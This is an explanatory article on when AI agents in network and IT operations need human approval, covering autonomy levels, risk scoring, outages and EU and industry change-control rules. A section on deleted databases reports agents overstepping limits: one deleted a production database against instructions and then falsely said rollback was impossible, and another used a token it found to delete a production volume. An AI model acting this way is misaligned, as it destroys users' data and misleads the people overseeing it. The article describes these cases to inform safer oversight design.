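# Human approval of AI actions in IT and network operations, and when to loosen it

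## AI agents in IT and network operations, and what approval means

Organisations run their networks, cloud platforms and telephone systems from operations centres, where staff watch monitoring data, find faults and repair them. AI agents now do part of this work. An operations agent reads monitoring data, diagnoses faults, and proposes or executes changes through software tools. Many organisations let an agent change a live system only after an authorised person has approved the action. This approval step may stop a harmful change, but it also delays every useful one until someone reviews it. Operators must therefore decide which actions need approval and what evidence would justify removing that requirement.

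### One fault, from alert to repair

In an invented but ordinary case, the staff on one floor of an office lose their wireless connection at ten past nine on a weekday. Alerts reach the operations centre within a minute. One access point, the ceiling-mounted radio that connects laptops and phones to the wired network, has stopped responding, and nearby access points have a rush of new connections and falling speeds. IT staff call this an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality.

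Somebody now has to work out which alert marks the fault and which ones are only its consequences. To do this, an agent needs telemetry and context about the network, according to Jason Lovelace of IBM, whose advice appears in LeMagIT's *AIOps et réseau*. Telemetry is the stream of measurements from the devices, and a lag of even a few minutes can spoil it. Context lets the agent tell an isolated problem from a symptom of something larger.

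In the office, the agent finds that the switch still supplies power to the unresponsive access point and that nobody has changed the configuration (a device's stored settings) since the previous week. Memory use on the access point climbed all night, and then the readings stopped. The agent identifies a software hang as the cause and proposes a restart. An engineer reads the proposal and the evidence, checks that the access point serves only that floor, and approves the restart. The agent turns the power off and on at the switch port, waits for the access point to come back, and confirms that laptops have reconnected. The time to resolution runs from the first loss of service to that confirmation, including the minutes the proposal spent in the engineer's queue.

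The engineer might have known something that wasn't in the telemetry. If a technician was moving cables in the wiring cupboard that morning, for example, a restart would have fixed nothing and might have got in the technician's way.

Older automation left less for a reviewer to catch at the approval step. ITWeb's *What agentic NetOps actually means* distinguishes agents from earlier tools, following a SANS research paper sponsored by the security vendor AlgoSec. AIOps tools identify and correlate problems, and security orchestration tools run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps written in advance. An agent selects and orders the actions itself. A colleague can review a playbook months before anyone needs it, but an agent may compose its plan during the incident, so the approval step may be the first time a person sees it.

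### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Rules for approving changes are much older than AI agents. In IT service management, a change means adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service. ITIL, the most widely used guidance in the field, distinguishes three types of change.

- A standard change is low-risk and well understood, and it follows a documented procedure. Management authorises it in advance, so an engineer who follows the procedure needs no new approval.
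- A normal change goes through assessment, authorisation and scheduling each time. A team leader may authorise a small one, while a large one may go to a board.
- An emergency change cannot wait for that process, for instance because it would end a major outage or close a security hole under attack. One manager or a small group authorises it quickly, and some of the documentation follows afterwards.

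Many organisations would treat the access point restart as a standard change, and some would not record it as a change at all because it leaves the configuration as it was. A routing policy change would ordinarily go through as a normal change, because it alters the rules routers use to choose paths between sites or to other networks, and a mistake can misdirect traffic for the whole company.

A standing pre-approval is a form of delegated authority. A manager who puts access point restarts on the list of standard changes decides once for a class of action, meaning actions of one type, on one kind of target, under stated conditions, instead of approving each restart. She is also accountable for restarts she will never see. Letting an agent restart access points without asking extends an arrangement that operations teams have used for decades, though in some sectors laws and contracts limit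 how far it can go.

An experienced engineer following a written procedure will often notice when it does not fit the situation, and stop. When an AI agent takes over the work, the old approval for engineers is no evidence of whether the agent will do the same, so this needs to be tested.

The stated conditions can also stop being true without anyone noticing. *AI-Driven NetOps* (McGillicuddy, 2026), by an analyst at the research firm EMA, includes an account from a network tools architect at a Fortune 500 company with 40,000 sites that are identical on paper. The architect thought that truly identical sites could be good candidates for full automation, but in practice people alter the cabling and plug in unauthorised hardware. A pre-approval written for the standard site would then cover thousands of sites that no longer match it.

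### Who decides, and when

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it runs. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches, can intervene and reviews the result afterwards. The difference matters when nobody responds. If the engineer in the office case is in a meeting, an agent that needs approval does nothing and the floor stays offline, while an agent with a human on the loop goes ahead even if its diagnosis is wrong.

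Running a real system requires more than two terms, because "on the loop" covers both an engineer who has ten minutes to stop an action and one who reads about it the next morning. Four autonomy levels separate these cases: an agent may advise, act after approval, act unless someone vetoes the action in time, or act and report. Each class of action has a separate level, so the same agent may restart access points on its own but only advise on routing.

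These levels shorten a much older scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. At their level 1 the person does the whole job, and at level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

| Autonomy level | What the person does | Sheridan and Verplank | Nearest TM Forum level |
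|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reads the diagnosis, decides, and makes the change | 2 to 4 | No close match |
| Act after approval | Accepts or rejects each proposed action before it runs | 5 | 2, and part of 3 |
| Act unless vetoed in time | Receives notice and can stop the action before a deadline | 6 | No separate level; closest to 3 |
| Act and report | Sets limits beforehand, watches, intervenes if necessary, reviews afterwards | 7 | 4 |

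The table leaves out Sheridan and Verplank's levels 8 to 10, at which the computer reports only on request or at its own discretion, because a team that has to explain its outages needs a record of every action.

Telecoms operators mostly use the scale in the last column. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), an industry association white paper, divides network operations into five tasks: execution, awareness, analysis, decision and intent (setting the goal the network should meet). Each level assigns each task to people, systems or both. At level 0, people carry out every task, with some help from monitoring. At level 1, the system runs preset, repetitive subtasks and people do the rest. At level 2, the system handles execution, but people still make the decisions. At level 3, people and the system share the decisions. At level 4, people share only the setting of intent with the system,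 and at level 5 the system does every task.

The division of tasks between people and the system has changed slightly since 2019. Cisco's *Autonomous Networks for Service Providers* (2025), a vendor white paper, and iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, which reproduces a specification from the mobile standards body 3GPP, both assign the system some of the awareness work at level 1 and some of the analysis at level 2. Like the 2019 version, they leave decisions to people up to level 2.

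The main change comes between levels 3 and 4. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) says that at level 3 machines help people decide and still rely on human oversight, while at level 4 the network makes the decisions. More than a dozen operators have pledged to aim for level 4 in several parts of their networks between 2025 and 2027. They will still employ engineers. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* says the most common misreading of the scale is that a level 4 network has no operations team. Cisco placed most operators at level 2 in 2025.

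The telecoms scale is a poor guide to whether an approval step exists, because it describes how an operator runs part of its network, not what happens to each proposed action. On the scale, machines also take over execution first and analysis later. But an agent built on a language model often starts out able to diagnose a fault without having permission to change a device, which is why "advise" has no close match in the table.

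Scoring makes this worse. Cisco reproduces an assessment sheet that scores each of five tasks 0 if people do it, 1 if systems do it and one half if they share it, then adds up the scores. Level 3 comes to 3 points. But a network also gets 3 points if its systems do all the execution, awareness and analysis while an engineer approves every action. An operator or regulator who hears "level 3" should therefore ask who decides, and for which actions.

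### Why a wrong change can matter so much

Network engineers keep lines of communication, medical equipment, financial transactions and the electricity supply running, according to *From automated response to reasoning* (Phillips, 2026). If a hospital's network goes down, staff may lose access to patient records and test results when they need them.

In July 2022, a routing configuration change at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom operators, took down its mobile and internet services across the country. Card payments failed, and many customers could not reach emergency services. Rogers' engineers also lost the management network they would normally have used to fix the problem. People had planned and made the change without any AI agent.

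A particular hazard of network work is that a bad command can cut off the only route for undoing it. Engineers usually reach a distant router over the network that the router helps to carry, so if that connection fails, someone may have to drive to the building. Careful operators keep a separate path for management traffic, but the separation is not always complete. Approval requests sent by chat or email over the affected network can fail in the same way, and the agent may then be waiting for an answer from an engineer who never received the request.

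### What organisations allow in 2026

TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) cites a May survey of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America by the research firm Omdia. In the survey, 81% said they were using, piloting or planning to use AI agents in IT operations, more than in any other area. The figure doesn't show how much those agents are allowed to do.

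The May 2026 survey by the analyst firm theCUBE Research is a better guide. It covered how 330 IT professionals used AI in networking decisions, and the firm's analyst Bob Laliberte gave the results to TechTarget. Only 1.2% used AI just for alerts and 10% just for recommendations. About 60% used recommendations with manually triggered automation, which is close to "act after approval" because the software does the work once a person has started it. A further 28.5% allowed autonomous actions. Laliberte's earlier surveys had usually found about 20% using AI for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous actions. The share using AI just for alerts has therefore changed the most, and autonomous actions gained only about half of what it lost. When asked for the biggest barrier to autonomous actions, 59.7% chose "Trust or time to validate and be comfortable with the technology".

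That picture doesn't fit well with LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026), which describes network agents as still mostly advisory. Most likely, "advisory" there includes agents that carry out a repair once somebody approves it. Vendors already sell such agents. Cisco's, for example, begin a repair after confirmation, according to *Cisco expands AgenticOps with AI for network and security* (Söldner and Brinkmann, 2026).

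The most quoted figures come from vendors, who have an interest in the results. Cisco, which sells agents for network operations, published a survey in September 2026 that Omdia had carried out. Omdia surveyed 1,000 decision-makers in IT and network operations at organisations with 500 or more employees in North America, Western Europe and Asia-Pacific, according to ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？* (2026). Of these, 80% were comfortable with a "high or fully autonomous role" for AI, but most of that 80% wanted a human to approve its actions. Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reports that 56% of all respondents would accept such a role only with human approval, and 24% would accept it with no human oversight. The survey also found that 82% were comfortable with AI making certain categories of production change on its own.

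Desmond also reports that 51% of respondents already use agents in production to take corrective action, but this may cover only those that use AI. An earlier preview, Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), gives 51% "of AI-using organizations" in one place and of all organisations in another, and mentions 1,396 respondents instead of 1,000. Three-quarters of the final sample use AI in network operations, so if the 51% refers only to them, the share of all organisations is about 38%.

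Cisco bases its case for more autonomy on the volume of alerts. An average organisation receives about 4,100 alerts a day, roughly half of them from the network, and one person can close about 21 a day, so Cisco calculates that clearing the network alerts by hand would take some 100 specialists. Staff close 46% of alerts without investigating them. These figures show a shortage of people to investigate, which an agent that only advises could also relieve. They are weaker evidence about approval, since many alerts lead to no change. Infobae's *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes con agentes* (2026) reports a more relevant result, that 57% of respondents said their current change processes could not keep up with the pace now demanded of them.

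Extreme Networks, another equipment vendor, found the same split between narrow and general permission. Its head of AI engineering, Nispel (2026), reports in *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* that 89% of leaders would let agents carry out certain narrowly defined actions on the network without oversight, but only 10% would leave all decisions to the AI. The survey covered only 200 technology executives, according to Extreme Networks' *State of AI for Networking 2026* (2026).

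EMA surveyed 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe in November 2025, and McGillicuddy published the results in January in a report prepared for a sponsor. EMA asked how ready their organisations were to let their existing AI tools take automated actions on the network "without human involvement". In response, 47.6% chose "We want to do this extensively", 50% wanted it only for low-risk operations, and 2% did not want it at all. These answers describe what respondents wanted, so the 47.6% figure does not measure how many organisations are prepared to do it. Only 31% said they completely trusted the insights their AI tools provided.

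In the same survey, 47% of respondents reported that their AI tools gave false or mistaken insights somewhat or very often. Engineers and architects were more likely to report such errors than middle managers and executives. This is a reason to be especially cautious about the Cisco and Extreme figures, because both companies surveyed decision-makers, and the engineers who use the tools every day might have answered differently.

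## Sorting actions by the harm a wrong one can do

Most respondents in these surveys would let AI make some changes on its own, but the headline figures don't show which ones. An operator has to decide that for each kind of action. One workable method is to list everything the agent can do, group the actions into classes, and score each class by the harm a wrong action could cause. An action can be wrong because the agent mistyped a setting, sent the command to the wrong device, or repaired a fault that wasn't there. The scores don't include how often the agent makes such mistakes, which only testing can establish.

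### Listing and grouping the actions

The list of actions should start from the permissions on the agent's accounts, because a tool's description may cover only part of what the tool can do. A tool for managing web addresses may log in with an account that can also delete servers. An agent with a general command line can run anything its account allows, so all of those permissions belong on the list. Somebody should also search the files the agent can read for passwords and access tokens (strings that let software log in), since the agent could use them.

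*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes four risk levels for an agent system in a large cloud network: read-only, low-risk modification, high-risk modification and destructive. These levels are useful for a rough first sort, but Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, gives no rule for separating low-risk modifications from high-risk ones, and most of the difficult cases involve that distinction.

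The conditions for each class of action should include how many targets the action affects at once. Google's system for regulating changes to its data-centre networks normally requires staff to move traffic off equipment before they change it. In *CAPA*, Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024) report an exception for most changes to the switch at the top of a single server rack, because its failure would affect only a handful of machines. The exception does not apply when a change affects many of these switches at once.

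### Scoring each class

Five factors cover most of what matters. A higher score is worse.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | One device or one floor | One site or one service | Several sites, or something many services depend on |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo the harm remotely in minutes, by a method they have tested | Undoing it takes hours | Some harm is permanent, or the action can cut off the means of undoing it |
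| Speed of harm | Hours | Minutes | Seconds |
| Ease of detection | Monitoring shows the harm within minutes | It shows when users complain or someone runs a test | It may stay hidden for weeks |
| Familiarity | The team has often seen this fault and this repair | A known repair in unusual circumstances | A new fault or a new repair |

The reversibility score measures how easily the harm can be undone, and harm may remain after the command is reversed. An engineer can remove a bad firewall rule in seconds, but that won't retrieve data that an intruder copied while the rule was in place.

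Unlike the other factors, familiarity depends on the incident. A team can score a typical case in advance, but an unusual one should count as a separate class with a lower autonomy level. Malik's system uses statistical methods to detect incidents that differ from known patterns, then brings in a person.

### Calculating the blast radius

Malik describes a system that makes three checks before any repair. It traces which services and customers would be harmed if the action failed, confirms that redundant equipment can cover for the target device, and looks for other work in progress that could worsen the effect. If the result exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and refers it to a person. Malik reports that no autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius, but does not say how many actions there were.

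A hypothetical office building has 600 people on twelve floors. Each floor has its own switch, and two larger switches, A and B, connect the floors to the rest of the company. A and B can each carry 40 gigabits per second, and the building needs 28 at its busiest. Eleven of the floor switches have cables to both A and B. The twelfth, which serves 50 people, is connected only to A because nobody installed its cable to B. A develops a memory fault, and the agent proposes restarting it, which takes ten minutes.

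First suppose that B is healthy. The trace shows that all 600 people use A but only the 50 on the twelfth floor depend on it. B would carry at most 28 gigabits, or 70% of its capacity, so it can take over from A. Nobody is working on B, its cables or its power supply. The blast radius is therefore 50 people for ten minutes, or longer if A fails to restart.

Now suppose B is already down with a failed power supply, and the agent proposes the same command for the same switch and fault. This time, all 600 people lose their connection when A stops, and if A doesn't start again, they stay offline until someone gets to the building. The blast radius score rises from 1 to 2. A restart could still be the right decision if A is about to fail anyway, but an engineer should make that decision, and might well repair B first.

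B can also be running but have too little capacity. If one of the two 20-gigabit cables from B to the company network has failed, B can carry only 20 of the 28 gigabits at the busiest hour, and the remaining 8, more than a quarter of the building's traffic, can't get through. A check that only confirms B is running would miss this.

Work in progress matters most when neither team knows what the other is doing. If another team begins upgrading B while the agent's proposed restart waits for approval, each job is safe alone, but together they cut off the building. The agent should repeat all three checks immediately before it acts, even if an engineer approved the restart half an hour earlier.

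Google enforces a similar rule in software. The network that controls its data-centre switches generally has equipment in pairs, and Liu and colleagues write that staff cannot take traffic off either device in a pair unless both are healthy. Most other parts of these networks have four independent sections, three of which can carry the load, so one can be out of service at a time. Unplanned failures count towards this limit, as planned work does. The disadvantage is that the rules can hold up an operation indefinitely unless a person intervenes.

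### How engineers have misjudged it

Engineers at Google got these estimates wrong long before AI agents. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed 103 reports that Google staff had written after serious network failures over two years. In nearly 70 of the failures, the part of the network that failed was undergoing a management operation, such as an upgrade or a configuration change.

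The operation may not have caused the failure in every case. The figure also can't be turned into a failure rate, because Google's count of 58 such operations scheduled in a typical week leaves out some automated ones, and staff wrote reports only on new kinds of failure. More recent evidence from Google still supports the link. Liu and colleagues attribute at least 58% of outages in its data-centre networks since 2018 to management operations.

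Some of the failures in the 2016 study began when engineers misjudged the blast radius. To work on a power supply, they planned to switch off 30% of a data centre's network switches at a time and expected to lose about 30% of capacity. They lost more than half because of how the network and the power system were laid out. In another operation, scheduled to last five days, engineers misjudged the remaining capacity by a factor of two, and then failures in other cities sent extra traffic through the same equipment.

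Judging how far a wrong action could spread requires tracing software dependencies as well as cables, not just counting devices. In 2019 Google made a change intended for a single job scheduler, a program that decides which machines run which software. According to Liu and colleagues, the change brought down the network controllers in many zones. Google had divided its switches, controllers and control machines into independent groups so that one failure would not spread, but it had overlooked the scheduler that ran the controllers.

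### Choosing a starting level

The scores below are for an ordinary office network and a new agent with no record. A hospital would score some of them higher.

| Action | Blast radius | Reversibility | Speed | Detection | Familiarity | Starting autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs with secrets removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Act and report |
| Read a full device configuration | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Act after approval |
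| Restart one access point | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Act after approval |
| Restart one switch of a pair, partner healthy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Act after approval |
| Add a firewall rule allowing traffic between two internal systems | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Act after approval |
| Change a routing policy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Act after approval |
| Install new firmware on a switch | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Advise |
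| Delete a backup | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Advise |

An action that scores 1 on every factor may start at "act and report", an action that scores 3 for reversibility starts at "advise", and everything else starts at "act after approval". No action starts at "act unless vetoed in time". That level requires nearly as much evidence as letting the agent act alone, because the action goes ahead if nobody reads the notice.

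Adding up the scores would be a mistake. Deleting a backup has a total of 11, the same as the firewall rule and less than the routing change's 12, because the deletion does no harm until somebody needs the backup. The total doesn't show that by then it's too late to recover it.

Several of the scores depend on conditions. A routing change scores 2 for reversibility only if engineers have a separate, tested way to reach the routers. Without one, it scores 3 and the agent should only advise. Firmware scores 3 because some devices can't be rolled back to the earlier version, so a team that has tested rollback on its own device model could lower the score. Restarting an access point doesn't qualify for "act and report" only because a mistaken restart disconnects people immediately, so it is a good early candidate for more autonomy.

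### Why names mislead, and what reading can expose

As with the restart of switch A, the harm a command can do depends more on its target and the state of the network than on the purpose its name usually describes. Govindan and colleagues describe a case in which staff meant to take traffic off two devices but took it off hundreds because of a mistake in a wildcard, a pattern that selects devices by name. For changes of this size, Google now requires a second list, from a separate source, of the devices to leave alone.

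Commands that only read data can do harm too. Some debugging commands make a router produce so much output that it can no longer work normally. More commonly, read-only commands expose secrets. Device configurations often contain passwords and encryption keys, and programs sometimes write access tokens into their logs by mistake. An agent that reads this material may copy it into a ticket or a chat channel, or send it to the company that hosts the model. It is safest to remove secrets before the text reaches the agent, so the table gives separate levels for cleaned logs and full configurations.

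### The scheme applied to Facebook's outage

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres, had taken down every connection in it. Facebook had an audit tool to block such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021).

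The damage then spread through an automatic safeguard. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, were still running at smaller sites. Facebook had configured them to stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, because that normally means a faulty connection. They all lost contact at once and stopped advertising, so nobody outside could find Facebook's servers. A trace of the command's blast radius would have had to include this reaction as well as the backbone.

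Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network or the out-of-band network, the separate path for managing equipment. The loss of DNS had also broken many of their repair tools. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them. Even after the backbone came back, staff had to restore services gradually, because a surge in traffic could have caused new crashes.

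This command gets 3 for blast radius, reversibility and speed when it is scored by what it was able to do, so an agent should only advise. Someone who scored it by its purpose would have called it a routine measurement and given it 1 on every factor, which would have let an agent run it without asking. The scheme works for this command only if the team knows what it can do when it goes wrong, and finding that out may take a trial on an isolated network. Requiring approval might not have helped, because a reviewer would have had little reason to refuse a capacity check during routine maintenance.

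### The scheme applied to deleted databases

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 involved AI coding agents, which write and run software. They are relevant to operations because each agent could access a production system, the live system that customers use.

The first was in July 2025, when an agent from the coding service Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent then told him that rolling the database back to its earlier state was impossible, but Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. A team should therefore base its reversibility score on a restore it has tested rather than on the agent's opinion. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's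 chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases.

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, while moving another website to Amazon's cloud. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written as alexeyondata, he explains that his AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes whole sets of servers and networks. Fortune (2026) traces the error to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the live system as duplicates to clean up. The deletion also removed the automated snapshots, though Grigorev later recovered the database. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Code had advised against putting both sites on shared infrastructure, but Grigorev didn't want the trouble and cost of two setups.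 Sharing the infrastructure meant that a mistake in work on the other site could also damage the course platform.

The third case shows most clearly how a risky action can be missing from the list. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups in the same volume appeared to be deleted too. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy.

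In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which agrees with Crane's about the deletion but differs on two points. Abdelwahab writes that the backups had only looked unavailable and that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane had also complained that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Both men have an interest in who gets blamed, but they agree that the token allowed far more than the job required.

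Almost anyone would score deleting a production volume 3 for blast radius, reversibility and speed. But Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. A list of the agent's official tools would have left the deletion out, and an approval step attached to those tools would not have stopped a request sent straight to Railway. To find the danger in advance, someone would have had to search the agent's files for tokens and check what each one permitted.

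The case also shows that the same action can need two scores. A volume deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, while one deleted through its API was lost immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Deleting a volume could now score 1 for reversibility instead of 3, if someone would notice the loss within two days.

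## Finding the approvals that laws and standards require

If a law, an industry standard or a contract requires somebody to authorise a change, an organisation can't decide on its own to drop that approval, even if the harm score is low and the agent performs well. The exact wording matters, because some rules require an approver who is independent of whoever makes the change, while others require only a record. Few specify whether one approval can cover a whole class of action.

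### When the EU AI Act covers network automation

Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. For networks, the relevant entry is Annex III, point 2, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health, safety and property.

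A list in another EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, defines "critical digital infrastructure". The list includes cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points and public telecoms networks, but not an ordinary company's office network. The European Commission's draft guidelines also require the organisation using the system to have official status as a critical entity, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another.

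In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's preamble says that systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency have no safety function.

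For this reason, much network automation falls outside the category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. The page's example of a high-risk system is one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald notes that the draft guidelines also exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity.

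None of these examples is an agent that changes a live network, but the second half of the definition could cover one. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system with no safety purpose can still be a safety component because of the consequences of a malfunction. An agent that controls routing for a public mobile network might qualify, because people call ambulances over that network. Under McCann FitzGerald's narrower account of the guidelines, the system must protect the infrastructure directly.

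The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) don't settle the disagreement, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They were still a draft on 12 November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). A telecoms operator whose network carries emergency calls should get legal advice before it assumes its agent is exempt.

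Removing an approval step could change whether a system is classified as high-risk. In its electricity examples, the European Commission excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages, partly because the system does not act by itself. For roads, it excludes software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes, but includes a system that adjusts traffic lights. An operator that relies on similar reasoning should check the classification again before its agent moves from advising to acting. Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee exemption, however. Legal 500 reports that, under the guidelines on employment, a system can be high-risk even though a human formally makes the final decision.

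### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

If an agent is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act applies. Its first paragraph, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. activeMind.legal lists most of the abilities that overseers must have. These include the ability to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

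Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action of a network agent. An agent at "act and report" could meet its terms if an engineer can follow what it does and stop it. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for infrastructure.

Approval may still be necessary in practice. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and a stop button is little use against a routing change that does its damage in seconds. The agent's supplier may decide that such changes need approval and say so in the instructions for use. Article 26 would then require the operator to follow them.

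An approval step doesn't automatically satisfy Article 14 either, because an engineer who accepts every proposal without reading it provides no effective oversight. The article mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, as an agent at "act after approval" does.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The new date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to show compliance, the one on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

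A high-risk system already in service before December 2027 comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. McCann FitzGerald adds that public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An operator that gives an old agent new powers in 2028 should check whether this counts as a significant change.

The amended Article 4 already requires every organisation that uses AI at work, whatever the risk category, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Training engineers to judge an agent's proposals would be a sensible part of that.

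### Change-control rules that apply whoever makes the change

Most approvals that operators face come from older rules about changing computer systems. These rules apply whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent makes the change.

**NIS2.** The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors, mostly through national laws. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, in force since November 2024, adds detailed requirements for certain digital businesses, including providers of cloud, data centre and managed IT services. Point 6.4 of its annex requires them to follow change-management procedures for software, hardware and configuration. They must document changes and, based on their risk assessment, test them and assess their likely impact beforehand. They may depart from the procedure in an emergency if they record the result and the reason. The point does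 not require a named approver, so a pre-approved class of changes is compatible with it as long as the agent records each change. Another point requires providers to separate conflicting duties where applicable.

**The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act** is stricter. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their information and communication systems. Article 17 of a supplementary regulation, (EU) 2024/1774, requires the function that approves a change to be independent of the functions that request and implement it. An agent may therefore both request and carry out a change, but neither the agent nor the team that runs it should approve that change. Firms may approve emergency changes after making them.

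Neither text mentions standard changes. A bank can argue that an independent manager who approves a narrowly defined class of changes has approved every change within it, especially because the law requires firms to base their procedures on risk. This reading is reasonable, but a supervisor may disagree, so the bank should put the argument in writing and raise it with its supervisor before relying on it.

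**NERC CIP-010.** The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Version 4 of CIP-010 took effect in the United States in October 2022. NERC has since written version 5 to suit virtual machines, so operators need to check which version applies to them and from what date. Version 4 requires a baseline for each of the more critical systems, which records its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The operator must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline. Before making the change, it must also identify which security controls the change could affect, and it must check those controls afterwards.

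The standard does not require separation of duties, but one of its examples of suitable evidence is an electronic authorisation for each change from the person or group with authority to approve it. Other evidence is also acceptable, so class approval isn't ruled out, but an operator that relies on it takes a greater risk at its next audit than one that authorises each change. A plain restart needs no authorisation under this requirement because it leaves the baseline unchanged, but installing new firmware does need it.

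**PCI DSS.** The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard binds businesses through their contracts with banks and card companies. Requirement 6.5.1 of version 4.0.1 covers changes to production systems that handle card data or could affect its security. Each change needs a stated reason, a record of its effect on security, "documented change approval by authorized parties", testing and a way back to a secure state. Requirement 1.2.2 applies the same process to firewall settings. The approver doesn't have to be independent of the person who makes the change, although another requirement separates roles between test and production environments. The standard doesn't specify whether approving a class of changes is enough, so the assessor's view matters.

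| Rule | Approval | Separation of duties | Can one approval cover a class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 implementing regulation | Procedure and record; no named approver | Where duties conflict | Yes, if the procedure covers it and the agent records each change |
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Required for all changes | Approver independent of requester and implementer | Arguably; raise it with the supervisor |
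| NERC CIP-010-4 | Authorisation of changes to the baseline | Not required | Uncertain; authorising each change is safer |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Documented approval by authorised parties | Between test and production roles | Possibly; agree it with the assessor |

None of these rules requires a change board, the committee that reviews changes in many large organisations. An organisation that sends every change to such a board is usually following its own policy, which it can amend.

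### Guidance without legal force

Governments have also published advice specifically about AI. Nobody can be fined for ignoring it, but an auditor or insurer may ask an organisation why it did.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies want people to stay responsible for safety, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in these systems. They address reversibility only indirectly, by recommending that operators plan for critical operations to continue if the AI fails. Office IT doesn't need advice this strict, but it is a good reason to keep agents at "advise" where a network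 change could stop a physical process.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners, applies more directly to operations agents. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The guidance also advises organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency gains while methods for testing and securing agents are still immature.

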